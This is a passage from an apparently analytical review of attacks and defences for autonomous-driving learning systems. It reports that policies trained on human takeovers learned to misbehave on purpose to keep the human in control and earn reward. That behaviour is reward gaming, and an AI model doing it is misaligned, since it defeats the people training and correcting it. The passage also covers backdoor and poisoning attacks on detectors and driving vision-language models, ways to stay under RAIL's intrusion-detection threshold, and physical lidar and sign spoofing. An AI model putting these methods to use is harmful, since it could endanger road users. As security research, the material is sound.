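A developer who downloads a trained model never sees the training images, so a reviewer cannot check them. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process and uploads the trained model to a public platform. The trigger was fluorescent ink on a traffic sign. The ink is invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it, and then it looks like graffiti.

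They trained two object detectors and two vision-language models on German and Chinese sign datasets and tested them on 104 real photographs. Depending on the attack, the model missed a sign, reported a sign on a blank board or mistook one sign for another. The attacks' success rates ranged from 94% to 100%, while the detectors' accuracy on clean images fell by an average of only 0.14 percentage points. In a separate test on one of the vision-language models, the success rate exceeded 79% once poisoned examples made up more than 4% of the training data.

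In the main test, the camera was 5 metres from the sign. The attack succeeded much less often beyond 20 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about a second and a half. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to read it. Their argument is plausible for a stop sign in slow traffic but less so for a speed limit sign on a fast road.

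Yuan and colleagues tried two defences. Compressing the images had almost no effect. STRIP, a scanning method, lays other pictures over the input and checks whether the model's output stays unusually constant, which suggests that a trigger is controlling it. STRIP lowered the attack's success rate by less than 3 percentage points on average, probably in part because the added pictures sometimes covered the ink. Han and colleagues explain that STRIP can't be used on lane detectors because it compares predicted classes, whereas a lane detector outputs lines.

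Many of the available defences come from general image recognition. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of attacks and defences by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, included 115 papers on defences, only 33 of which were specific to autonomous systems. Some of the evidence on attacks is general too. *Dangerous Cloak* (Al-Sarawi, Nepal and Abbott, 2022) tested backdoors in ordinary object detectors on 19 videos and concluded that a validation set alone cannot reveal them. Its attack was robust to changes in distance, angle and lighting, whereas *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticised existing attacks for lacking robustness to physical conditions. The two findings could apply to different triggers, so a developer can't assume that a backdoor will fail outdoors.

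### Models that answer questions about the road

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to answer questions such as whether it is safe to turn. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) poisoned DriveLM-nuScenes, a dataset of questions and answers about recorded driving scenes. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question in Chinese instead of English. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on both a small model and a larger one. With 5% poisoned, it succeeded 85% of the time on the small model and 95% on the larger one, and with 10% it succeeded 100% of the time on both. The backdoor almost never activated by accident.

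The graffiti contributed surprisingly little. At 10% poisoning, graffiti alone succeeded 65% of the time on the small model and 20% on the larger one, while the Chinese question alone succeeded every time on both. Someone who can only paint a wall therefore has a much weaker attack than someone who can also change the question the car's model is asked. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests there may have been only about 20 triggered test cases, in which case 75% and 85% differ by two answers.

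The scores for the model's normal performance are mixed, although Wang and colleagues say the backdoor improved it. On the small model at 10% poisoning, one measure of how closely the answers matched the reference wording rose from 62.0 to 65.5, but another fell from 72.0 to 70.1. None of the scores measures driving. A reviewer or a simple language filter would probably notice Chinese questions in an English dataset, but such questions would not stand out in a multilingual one.

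An attacker can also delay a correct answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, added faint reflections to the front-camera images in 10% of their DriveLM training data. In these examples, they placed a long, irrelevant passage before each correct answer. The models produced the passage in 0% to 46% of triggered tests, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. If a model produces 50 words a second, the extra words add about a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

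Liu and colleagues report that performance on clean images stayed normal. A reviewer might well miss the reflections but would notice the text, because some of the poisoned answers began with an offer to tell a funny story. Outlier filtering would work well against this attack, since a program could flag unusually long answers, but it would not catch a poisoned answer that is short and wrong.

### Demonstrations in which every action is correct

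In behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, the training data pair what an expert saw with what the expert did. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) considers an attacker who can alter this dataset but not the training program or the finished policy. The attacker wants the policy to take a chosen action, such as accelerating at a red light, when a visual mark appears.

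The attacker could poison the demonstrations without falsifying any actions, for example by adding the mark only to frames in which the expert accelerated appropriately on an open road. The policy may then learn to associate the mark with acceleration. A reviewer who checks whether the expert drove sensibly will find nothing wrong, and a filter that removes strange manoeuvres will keep every poisoned frame. To detect the attack, the reviewer would have to notice the mark and see that it appears mainly when the car speeds up.

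Giving extra weight to human corrections makes this easier. If a fleet draws a fifth of its training samples from takeovers, as Gao and colleagues do, an attacker who marks 2.8% of the takeover frames puts the mark in about 0.55% of all samples. That share was enough to mislead the lane detectors in Han and colleagues' experiment, but a driving policy may not learn a trigger as easily. On the road, the mark also has to stay in view or appear at a critical moment, because a policy that replans ten times a second can correct one bad action almost immediately.

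Data provenance is a more suitable defence here than inspection. The company records each demonstration's car, driver and supplier, and signs the file so that later changes are detectable. This should catch someone who alters recordings in storage. It can't catch a supplier who poisons recordings before the company signs them, but once the company discovers the fraud, it can find all of that supplier's recordings and retrain without them.

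### Who decides which frames people label?

Active learning lets an attacker influence the training data without touching any labels. Emami and colleagues list applications ranging from the labelling of surveillance video to 3D object detection. To find the frames on which the model is least certain, a program can calculate the entropy of each prediction from the probability p_c that the model assigns to every possible class c:

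H = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The highest-scoring frames go to annotators, and after retraining, the program scores the remaining frames again. The following numbers are made up, but they show the weakness:

| Frame | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Signpost | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing in daylight | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.22 |
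| Person pushing a bicycle in daylight | 55% | 40% | 5% | 1.22 |
| Grey shape in thick fog | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.56 |

The model would probably learn most from a label for the person pushing a bicycle, which an annotator can supply in seconds. The foggy frame scores higher, but the annotator may not be able to tell what it shows.

Suppose a fleet collects a million frames and the company pays for 1,000 labels. If 1,000 nearly blank frames rank highest for labelling, they use up the budget, although they are only 0.1% of the collection. A week of fog could produce that many, and so could somebody who smears a lens, because a camera that records ten frames a second produces 1,000 bad frames in 100 seconds. The next round may also select blank frames, since guessed labels on some blank frames don't make others any clearer. Letting annotators mark frames as unusable, and training the model to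 recognise such frames, should help.

An attacker might instead want people to label particular frames. If he plants 20 among the million and the company picks 1,000 at random, there is a 98% chance that it picks none of them. If the company picks the frames with the highest entropy and the planted ones rank at the top, all 20 reach the annotators and make up 2% of the new labels. Honest annotators would still label them correctly, so the attacker needs frames that people misread, or pictures like those of Han and colleagues, for which a correct label becomes wrong when the picture is shrunk.

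A better uncertainty score blocks the simplest version of this attack. The developer trains several models and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. If every model gives the foggy shape the same 40/35/25 split, the score is 1.56 − 1.56 = 0. If half the models are 90% sure that the person with the bicycle is a pedestrian and half are 90% sure of a cyclist, the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, so the frame with the bicycle now comes first. The score could still fail if the models have seen so little fog that they disagree strongly about it, or if an attacker designs frames to make them disagree.

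The company can also cap the number of frames from any one car. With a limit of 5%, frames from the smeared camera get at most 50 of the 1,000 labels. Capping foggy frames as a group does more harm, because the system needs some of them to learn to drive in fog.

### Honest mistakes in fog

Several annotators can label the same frame and take a majority vote. If each of three annotators is wrong with probability e on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. The vote reduces an error rate of 5% to 0.7%, but it reduces a rate of 30% only to 22% and leaves a rate of 50% unchanged.

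Fog makes annotators err more often and makes their mistakes less independent. If three annotators label an image in which fog hides a lorry, all three will leave it out, and their agreement will make the label look reliable. Darkness has the same effect in camera images. In a sparse lidar scan, a distant pedestrian may be only a handful of points, and annotators have to guess where the body ends. Adding annotators can't recover information missing from the recording. It is more useful to show them later frames, recorded when the car was closer, or data from another sensor, provided an attacker hasn't altered those as well.

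Honest mistakes also make a dishonest annotator harder to detect. Suppose honest annotators get 2% of audit items wrong in clear weather and 30% wrong in fog, and a saboteur's error rate is 15 percentage points higher in both. Each person answers 20 audit items. In clear weather, a company that investigates anyone with three or more errors catches about 69% of saboteurs and wrongly suspects fewer than 1% of honest annotators. In fog, it would have to raise the threshold to about nine errors, which catches 59% of saboteurs and wrongly suspects 11% of honest annotators. A longer test would separate the two groups better, but someone would have to establish the correct answer for each foggy item by some means other than looking at the foggy scene.

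## Simulator experiments on systems that learn from human takeovers

When a driver takes the wheel, the takeover also produces labelled training data. The recording pairs the action the car was about to take with the action the driver took instead, and a training program can treat the first as wrong and the second as right. Most experiments on this kind of learning use simulators because a half-trained policy crashes often.

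### How a takeover becomes a lesson

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced a method called HACO. A person with a steering wheel and pedals watches the policy drive in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, and overrides it when necessary. A network learns a value for each action in each situation without using a reward formula. Training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action it replaced. The policy learns to choose high-value actions but keeps trying varied ones wherever the human lets it drive.

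This alone can produce a policy that depends on being rescued. Li and colleagues warn that the policy may learn to drive off the road on purpose, because the human then takes over and does the driving. HACO therefore charges a cost when a takeover begins:

C = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the policy's action and the human's, with each action treated as a vector of steering and acceleration. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes in a straight line, the vectors point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both brake in a straight line, the cost is 0. Using the angle helps when the human reacts late and the policy has already started to correct itself. A flat cost of 1 for every takeover would penalize that correction, and it gave worse results in the paper's tests.

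The formula does not account for the lengths of the action vectors. A policy that brakes lightly while the human brakes hard therefore receives no penalty, and only the value network can train it to brake harder.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) kept this arrangement and added a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind. A car that brakes sharply for a cone may protect itself but send a wave of braking through the cars that follow, and the penalty discourages this without any human input. That is sensible on a clear road, but a car that comes upon a lorry in fog may have to brake hard.

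*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. The training program pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. Values then spread backwards in time, because each action is worth slightly less than the best action in the situation it leads to. With a discount of 1% per step, an action ten steps before a correction can receive a value of about 0.90. A few seconds of human driving can therefore affect the values of actions over a much longer stretch of driving.

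Peng and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of giving a reward of +1 whenever the human was in control. The policy learned nothing useful and misbehaved constantly, because misbehaving kept the human in control and so earned the reward.

All three methods assume that the human was right. This assumption is doubtful, because drivers in Ren and colleagues' fleet records often intervened too late or when the policy's plan was fine. If a driver in fog brakes for a shadow, proxy value propagation pushes the value of the needless braking towards +1 and that of the correct action towards −1.

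### RAIL's risk score

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine takeover learning with an automatic safety layer and test the result under attack. Their system, RAIL, calculates three warning signals, each between 0 and 1:

- The steering signal compares the curve the car planned with the curve it is following. It should rise if someone tampers with the steering.
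- The proximity signal is e^(−t/τ), where t is the time to collision at the current closing speed and τ sets the time scale. It is close to 1 when a collision is imminent.
- The lidar signal measures how unusual the 72 lidar distances are compared with those recorded in normal driving. It should rise if someone fakes or blocks the returns.

RAIL combines them into an Intrusion Risk Score:

IRS = 1 − (1 − 0.3 · steering)(1 − 0.4 · proximity)(1 − 0.3 · lidar)

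The safety layer acts when the score exceeds 0.3. Putting some values into the formula shows what it takes to get there.

| Steering | Proximity | Lidar | Risk score | Does the safety layer act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | Yes |

Neither the steering signal nor the lidar signal can push the score over the threshold alone. If an attacker manipulates the steering on an empty road, the safety layer does nothing until another signal rises, even if the steering signal is at its maximum. Wasif and colleagues are right that a single high-confidence anomaly is enough to elevate the score, but the score stays below the threshold unless that anomaly is in the proximity signal.

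With the same weights, the formula can never give a higher risk than the signals' weighted sum, though they also write that it avoids the underestimation that comes from adding signals up. When three signals are at their maximum, the sum is 1 and the formula gives 0.71.

The formula for the steering signal also conflicts with the paper's description of it. The signal is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the mismatch between the planned and actual curves as a fraction of the largest feasible curve. It equals 0.5 when the mismatch is zero, but the paper describes a signal near zero for small errors. A car that followed its path perfectly would therefore have a risk score of at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

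The printed formula can give the reported average score of exactly 0.15 only if the other two signals stayed almost at zero throughout, even though the simulator was full of traffic and obstacles. Two variants of RAIL that kept the steering signal averaged 0.12, which the printed formula can't produce. The software probably uses a shifted function that starts at zero, but the paper doesn't give it, so it would be hard to rebuild RAIL from the paper alone.

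Fog would probably raise the lidar signal much as spoofing does, since both make the distances differ from those in clear driving. If fog held the signal at 0.9, the score would be 0.27 from lidar alone, and a proximity signal of just over 0.1 would push it past the threshold. RAIL would then intervene for much of a foggy drive. Some extra caution in fog is welcome, but a lidar signal already near its maximum is of little use for detecting an attack.

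### From a warning to a command

When the score is high enough, RAIL mixes the policy's action *a* with the action ã that a safeguard proposes:

u = (1 − α) · a + α · ã

The share α grows with the risk. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.4, a braking safeguard outputs −0.6 and α is 0.5, the car brakes lightly at −0.1. Averaging is usually harmless for speed, but for steering it can be worse than either option. If the policy steers left around a stopped car and the safeguard steers right, the average steers straight into the stopped car.

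Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, had people steer a simulated car at regular intervals. During training, they mixed the estimated value of the human's steering choice with that of the policy's. An equal mix performed worst, below even training without human input, which they attribute to conflicts between the two. Starting with full weight on the human and reducing it to zero worked best. The poor result from equal mixing gives some reason for concern about RAIL, but it doesn't carry over directly because they mixed values rather than steering commands.

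RAIL has several safeguards to choose from, such as a steering guard, a bias towards braking and a speed cap. It chooses with a contextual bandit, a simple learner that picks one option to suit the situation and gets feedback only on the option it picked. Each safeguard k has a list of learned weights θ_k, which the program multiplies by the three warning signals c to get a score. The probability of choosing it is

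p(k) = e^(θ_k · c) / Σ e^(θ_i · c)

If three safeguards score 2, 1 and 0, RAIL picks them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because it sometimes tries the lower-scoring safeguards, it can find out if one of them works better.

The feedback is 1 if no takeover follows within a set time, minus a small penalty for how much the safeguard changed the action. It therefore depends partly on the driver's attention. A safeguard gets credit whether or not it helped if a driver in fog misses a hazard and doesn't take over, and a good safeguard loses credit if a nervous driver takes over for no reason. Wasif and colleagues don't mention collisions in their description of the feedback.

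### RAIL under attack

The main tests used the MetaDrive simulator, with randomly generated roads, junctions and roundabouts, other traffic, and cones and barriers. RAIL trained for 30,000 steps, which is 50 minutes of driving at ten decisions a second. Without any attack, RAIL and HAIM-DRL each reached their destination in 85% of test episodes, and HACO in 83%. RAIL, HAIM-DRL and HACO averaged 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78 safety violations per episode, respectively. With only five training runs each, these differences in violations are too small to rank the systems.

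Learning from takeovers helped more during training. A standard reinforcement learner with a hand-written reward also reached 83%, but it needed a million steps and committed about 2,780 safety violations on the way, compared with 29 for RAIL. Wasif and colleagues write that every method had the same training budget, but their results table contradicts this.

They then tested two attacks. In control injection, the attacker adds a false amount to the steering or acceleration command, up to half of full scale, or about 10 degrees of steering. In the lidar attack, the attacker overwrites some lidar distances to create a phantom obstacle 4 metres ahead. The attacks come in 5-second bursts that recur every 30 seconds. PPO, the first policy in the table, is a reinforcement learner that trained without people.

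| Policy | Injection: reached destination | Injection: takeover | Injection: attack succeeded | Phantom: reached destination | Phantom: takeover | Phantom: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 23% | 85% | 62% | 49% | 21% | 23% |
| HACO | 58% | 90% | 75% | 74% | 24% | 29% |
| HAIM-DRL | 62% | 74% | 65% | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% | 80% | 3% | 11% |

RAIL has the best figure in every column. It reaches the destination somewhat more often than HAIM-DRL and needs far fewer takeovers, with half as many under control injection and 3% compared with 17% with the phantom.

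The percentages are not quite consistent. An episode counts as a success if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road, and an attack counts as a success if the attacked episode ends in a collision or off the road. If every episode contained an attack, the two rates could not add up to more than 100%, but under control injection they add up to 133% for HACO, 127% for HAIM-DRL and 102% for RAIL.

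The success and attack-success rates could both be correct if some episodes ended before the first burst. The success rate would then cover all episodes, and the attack-success rate would cover only those with an attack. HACO's figures would be consistent if at most 56% of its episodes contained an attack, but Wasif and colleagues don't report that share. Elsewhere they define a successful attack as a crash or road departure within 3 seconds after a burst, which is a different measure. The attack-success rates are therefore hard to interpret, even for ranking the policies, because the share of attacked episodes may differ between policies.

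The simulated attacker also inserts the false command after the policy but before the safety layer, which helps the defence because RAIL has a chance to correct it. An attacker who could send messages on the car's internal network close to the steering motor would act after the safety layer, and RAIL could then do much less.

The phantom test leaves out what may be the phantom's most likely effect, which is that the car brakes for nothing and the car behind runs into it or has to swerve. The attack measures count the test car's collisions and road departures but not its unnecessary stops, and the results under attack don't include speed. (Overwriting numbers in a simulator is also far easier than spoofing a real lidar from the roadside.)

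Neither attack adapts to the defence. An attacker who knew the formula could try to keep the score below 0.3, for example by altering the steering only when nothing was near the car.

### What each part of RAIL contributes

Wasif and colleagues removed or simplified one part of RAIL at a time.

| Version | Reached destination | Violations per episode | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAIL | 85% | 0.75 | 22.8 |
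| No steering signal | 78% | 0.80 | 22.7 |
| No proximity signal | 67% | 1.02 | 22.5 |
| No lidar signal | 83% | 0.77 | 23.3 |
| Fixed safeguard, no bandit | 79% | 1.10 | 19.7 |
| Equal weights for the signals | 81% | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| No penalty for using safeguards | 74% | 0.72 | 16.6 |

The proximity signal unsurprisingly matters most, since it is the only one that can trigger the safety layer by itself. Without the penalty for using safeguards, the car drove slowly and often failed to reach its destination, but it had slightly fewer violations.

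The figures for full RAIL match its results without attacks, so this comparison seems to describe ordinary driving. It is therefore a poor guide to security. The lidar signal is meant to detect spoofing, and removing it lowers performance by only two percentage points when there is no spoofing. A useful comparison would repeat the phantom attack with the lidar signal removed.

RAIL did less well in CARLA, a more detailed simulator. After 8,000 training steps, it reached its destination in 41% of episodes, compared with 38% for HAIM-DRL and 35% for HACO. However, it averaged 12.38 safety violations, more than HAIM-DRL (11.25) and HACO (12.14). The paper doesn't report how much the CARLA results varied between training runs, or any tests under attack in CARLA. The HAIM-DRL and HACO results may have been taken from another paper rather than rerun, since *Sky-Drive* (2025), which describes a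 simulation platform, reports the same 38% and 35%. If so, small differences in the set-up could account for RAIL's three-point lead over HAIM-DRL.

### Who took the wheel?

Wasif and colleagues call the takeovers human but don't say whether people or a program carried them out. The PPO policy trained without people, yet its takeover rate was 85% in episodes attacked by control injection, so a person or a program must have supervised it during the tests. If it was a program that read the simulator's true state, like the expert in Gao and colleagues' work, it could not have mistaken the phantom for a real obstacle. The low takeover rate under the phantom attack would then be weak evidence about real drivers, who may not know whether the obstacle is real.

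Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) explain in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* that their MetaDrive "human" is a policy trained for 20 million steps. This expert takes over whenever the learner picks an action to which the expert assigns a probability below 0.05. It reached its own destination only about 80% of the time and crashed about 10% of the time, so it presumably taught the learner some mistakes. In the tests on real robots, people supervised one legged and one wheeled robot, which learned their tasks within 15 minutes.

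Sygkounas and colleagues used people in a driving simulator, but the resources this required limited them to two training runs with human input, compared with five for the baselines. Participants steered at scheduled intervals rather than when they saw danger, so their interventions were more orderly than real takeovers. They also could not brake.

### Provoked takeovers as training data

HACO and proxy value propagation had to deal with policies that provoke takeovers, but an attacker could provoke them too. For example, an attacker could make a phantom obstacle appear under one motorway bridge every morning, so that the drivers of passing test cars take over and brake. The recordings would show a human overriding a policy that was driving correctly, and the attacker would have poisoned the training data without having access to it.

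The extra weight that training programs give to takeovers would help the attacker, just as it helps someone who tampers with the recordings. This is an inference from how the methods work, which Wasif and colleagues don't test. In the robot-learning method of Peng and colleagues, half of every training batch comes from takeovers, so if takeovers make up 5% of the data, each one counts ten times as much as it would if batches were drawn evenly from the data.

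RAIL's replay buffer gives takeovers the highest priority, but it corrects for this by reducing the effect of entries it draws more often. If takeovers make up 1% of the buffer and RAIL draws each one ten times as often as an ordinary entry, they make up about 9% of the samples. A full correction would return their influence to 1%, while a weaker one would leave the attacker with some advantage, and the paper doesn't give the correction's strength. Even a full correction wouldn't remove the reward penalty for each takeover, which teaches the policy to avoid whatever it was doing beforehand.

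The damage may depend on whether the car's sensors recorded what made the driver brake. If the lidar data contain the phantom, the policy may learn only to brake for similar phantoms. If the attacker dazzles the driver or triggers a false warning in the cabin, the recording contains no visible reason for the braking, and the policy may associate braking with the bridge.

A company could check whether each takeover was necessary. Sygkounas and colleagues built a tool that does this with recorded data. One model predicts how the drive would have continued without the human, another estimates whether it would have ended in a crash, and the program compares the total rewards with and without the takeover. The company could then remove the extra weight from takeovers that prevented nothing. The check would detect an unnecessary takeover by the dazzled driver more easily than one prompted by the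 phantom, because a model that uses the falsified lidar data would also predict a crash. To detect the second kind, the check would need data from a sensor that the attacker had not tampered with.

### Attackers that learn when to strike

RAIL's bursts arrive on a timer, but an attack can be more effective if it waits for the right moment. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) trained a program to choose when to attack driving policies in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The policies controlled only acceleration, and they had to turn left across traffic or merge from a ramp. They received the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. The attacking program had access to the policy's inner workings and could make small changes to these inputs, at most four times in an episode of up to 30 steps.

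Without attacks, the policies collided in at most 2% of episodes. Under the new attack, which made about three changes per episode, they collided in 56% to 82.5% of episodes, depending on the policy and the manoeuvre. In one of the six cases, a version of the attack trained without examples of earlier attacks caused more collisions than the new attack did (65.5% compared with 56%).

The result matters for systems like RAIL, which averages its risk score over recent moments before deciding how strongly to respond. Averaging prevents jerky reactions to sensor noise, but it also dampens brief spikes, and a well-timed attack may produce only a brief spike. None of the experiments described here tested RAIL against such an attack.

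Developers can also train a policy against such an attacker, a method called adversarial training. In Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attacker is rewarded only for causing collisions, not for making the car slow or uncomfortable. The driving policy, called IGCARL, is trained under two constraints. It must choose safe actions when its inputs are unaltered, and it must choose nearly the same acceleration when the attacker alters them. Fan and colleagues point out that methods based on human takeovers usually assume unaltered inputs.

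The experiments used left turns in SUMO to compare IGCARL with two ordinary reinforcement learners, PPO and SAC, and with DARRL, an earlier form of adversarial training. The table gives the share of turns completed without a collision.

| Largest change to any input | PPO | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 41.3% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
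| 0.03 | 3.5% | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

Adversarial training clearly helps against the larger changes. The headline improvement of 27.9% is relative; the absolute gap, between 68.2% and 87.2%, is 19 percentage points. IGCARL still failed in about one turn in eight.

In the last two rows, both adversarially trained policies did better against the larger changes than against the smaller ones. This is odd because an attacker who may change inputs by up to 0.05 can also change them by only 0.03, so a perfect attacker would never do worse with the higher limit. Either the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit, or the attacker at 0.05 had not found its best attack. In the second case, 87.2% overstates how safe the policy is.

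Neither RAIL nor the two SUMO studies include weather. SUMO supplied the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. In CARLA, RAIL's policy received a map-like overhead image, which fog would probably not change. Huang and colleagues list unusual road layouts, sudden traffic and obstacles among their uncertainties, but not weather. Sygkounas and colleagues varied the lighting and had animals cross the road, the closest any of these takeover experiments comes to bad conditions.

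Fan and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, partly to imitate sensor errors, and IGCARL's chosen acceleration shifted by no more than 0.15. They did not measure collisions in this test. Fog can also cause a different kind of error by hiding an oncoming lorry completely, so a policy that should receive data on the six nearest vehicles would receive data on only five.

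## Tests of sensors in bad weather and under physical attack

Unlike the policies in the SUMO experiments, a real car has to use light and radio waves to work out the positions of nearby vehicles. Fog affects light very differently from radio waves.

A lidar fires laser pulses at many angles and times their reflections, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a car 30 metres away and return, so the lidar records an echo with that delay as a point at 30 metres.

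Fog droplets are about 1 to 40 micrometres in size, according to *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset. They strongly scatter the infrared light that lidar uses because its wavelength, about 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, is close to their size. A 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, at least 100 times the size of a droplet, so its waves pass through fog almost undisturbed.

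Some of the scattered laser light doesn't reach the object or return to the sensor, which weakens the echo (attenuation). Droplets near the car also reflect some light straight back (backscatter), which the lidar may record as points in empty air. In a camera image, scattered light adds a grey haze that reduces contrast.

*FogDrive* defines visibility V as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. In uniform fog, an object at distance d keeps 0.05^(d/V) of its clear-air contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo keeps 0.05^(2d/V) of its clear-air strength, assuming that the fog scatters infrared about as strongly as visible light. The table applies these formulas to the three visibilities in the dataset.

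| Visibility | Camera contrast at 30 m | Lidar echo at 30 m | Camera contrast at 60 m | Lidar echo at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 58% | 34% | 34% | 11% |
| 100 m | 41% | 17% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 17% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

A lidar can register very weak echoes, so these figures don't mean that it always fails before the camera. But ordinary lidar processing keeps only the clear peaks in the returning light, and *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that in dense fog this step discards most of the returns from real objects. The *Fog-FWL* dataset keeps the whole recorded signal so that software can try to recover the lost returns. Its real recordings were made in artificial fog, and object detection results are due in a later version.

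### Glare, darkness and dirt

Glare saturates a camera. Each pixel can record light only up to a maximum, so a white lorry and the bright sky behind it may both reach that maximum and look identical. Software can't restore the difference because the camera never recorded it.

In darkness, a camera collects too little light. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly by about its square root, which is 1% for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness hardly affects them. Strong sunlight, however, adds background infrared that can mask weak lidar echoes.

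Dirt blocks part of a sensor's view until somebody cleans it off. On a lidar's cover, it can also reflect the pulse immediately and produce a false point very close to the car. Dirt is easier to recognise than fog because a dirty patch stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves behind it.

### Why benchmark scores can rise in fog

*RADE-Net* (2026) presents a detector that uses only radar and compares it with others on real recordings. Lidar detectors and camera-lidar detectors beat every radar-based one in normal weather, but their performance dropped drastically in fog, rain, sleet and snow. *RADE-Net* beat them in almost all the bad-weather categories.

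Surprisingly, all the radar and radar-camera detectors scored notably better in bad weather than in normal weather. The paper attributes this to differences in the number and distance of labelled objects in each weather category. Suppose a detector finds 90% of near cars and 50% of distant ones in any weather. If half the cars are near in the clear recordings and 80% are near in the foggy ones, it scores 70% in clear weather and 82% in fog. The same effect could hide part of a lidar's loss of performance in fog, so comparing separate clear and foggy drives can't isolate the effect of fog.

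Synthetic weather solves this problem because researchers can test the same scene with and without fog. *FogDrive* provides each camera and lidar frame clean and at the three fog densities. The accuracy of the results depends on the fog model. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) points out that bad weather in the CARLA simulator mainly changes the camera images, while the lidar works as if the air were clear. Any CARLA test that relies on the built-in weather therefore overstates how well lidar performs. The researchers added a physical model of scattering to the lidar data to correct this.

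Neither dataset degrades the radar data. Both papers justify this with real measurements of radar's stability, and *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* adds that no validated model of radar degradation exists. Leaving the radar data unchanged seems reasonable for fog, but the argument from droplet size is weaker for heavy rain, since raindrops can be a millimetre or more across. If an experiment on these datasets finds that radar helps in bad weather, that result will partly follow from the assumption that weather doesn't degrade radar.

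### Attacks on real sensors

An attacker who interferes with a sensor from outside needs no access to the car's software or training data. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, fired lasers at a moving car's lidar to hide objects from it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put printed patterns on road signs and drove commercial cars past them. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used signs with misleading text against vision-language models. The three studies tested different attacks on different systems, so the success rates in the table are not directly comparable.

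| Attack | Equipment | Distance and speed | Result | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding objects from lidar (Sato and colleagues) | Roadside lasers with an infrared camera and automatic aiming | From 110 m down to 20 m; car at 60 km/h | At least 96% success | Lidar on a moving car |
| Hiding objects from lidar (Sato and colleagues) | The same system | Car at 5 km/h, at night | Car failed to detect a car-sized object | Vehicle run by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving stack |
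| Hiding road signs (Wang and colleagues) | Printed stickers | From about 50 m; cars at 8 km/h | 2 of 30 combinations worked | Four commercial cars |
| Misleading text (Burbano and colleagues) | Signs added to photographs | Still images | 81.8% success | GPT-4o answering DriveLM's questions |
| Misleading text (Burbano and colleagues) | Printed signs | Images from a small robotic vehicle's camera | 88% to 93% success | GPT-4o giving the vehicle commands |

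### Lasers against a moving car

Researchers had been spoofing lidars for years, but mostly in laboratories. The earliest attack in Sato and colleagues' survey of physical tests worked from 1 metre away. It recorded the lidar's pulses and sent them back, so it could only create false points farther away than the attacker. No earlier attack in the survey worked from more than 15 metres or on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h.

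At long range, a lidar is hard to find and follow because it looks tiny in an ordinary camera image, even at 100 metres. Sato and colleagues located it by the infrared light it emits. Their main attack then overwhelmed the genuine echoes with rapid laser pulses.

The attack stayed effective until the car was 20 metres away, which the paper gives as the braking distance at 60 km/h. Stopping in that distance requires hard braking, at about 6.9 metres per second squared. If the hidden object is beside the attacker and the car takes half a second to react after the object appears, the car travels 8 metres before braking and hits the object at about 39 km/h.

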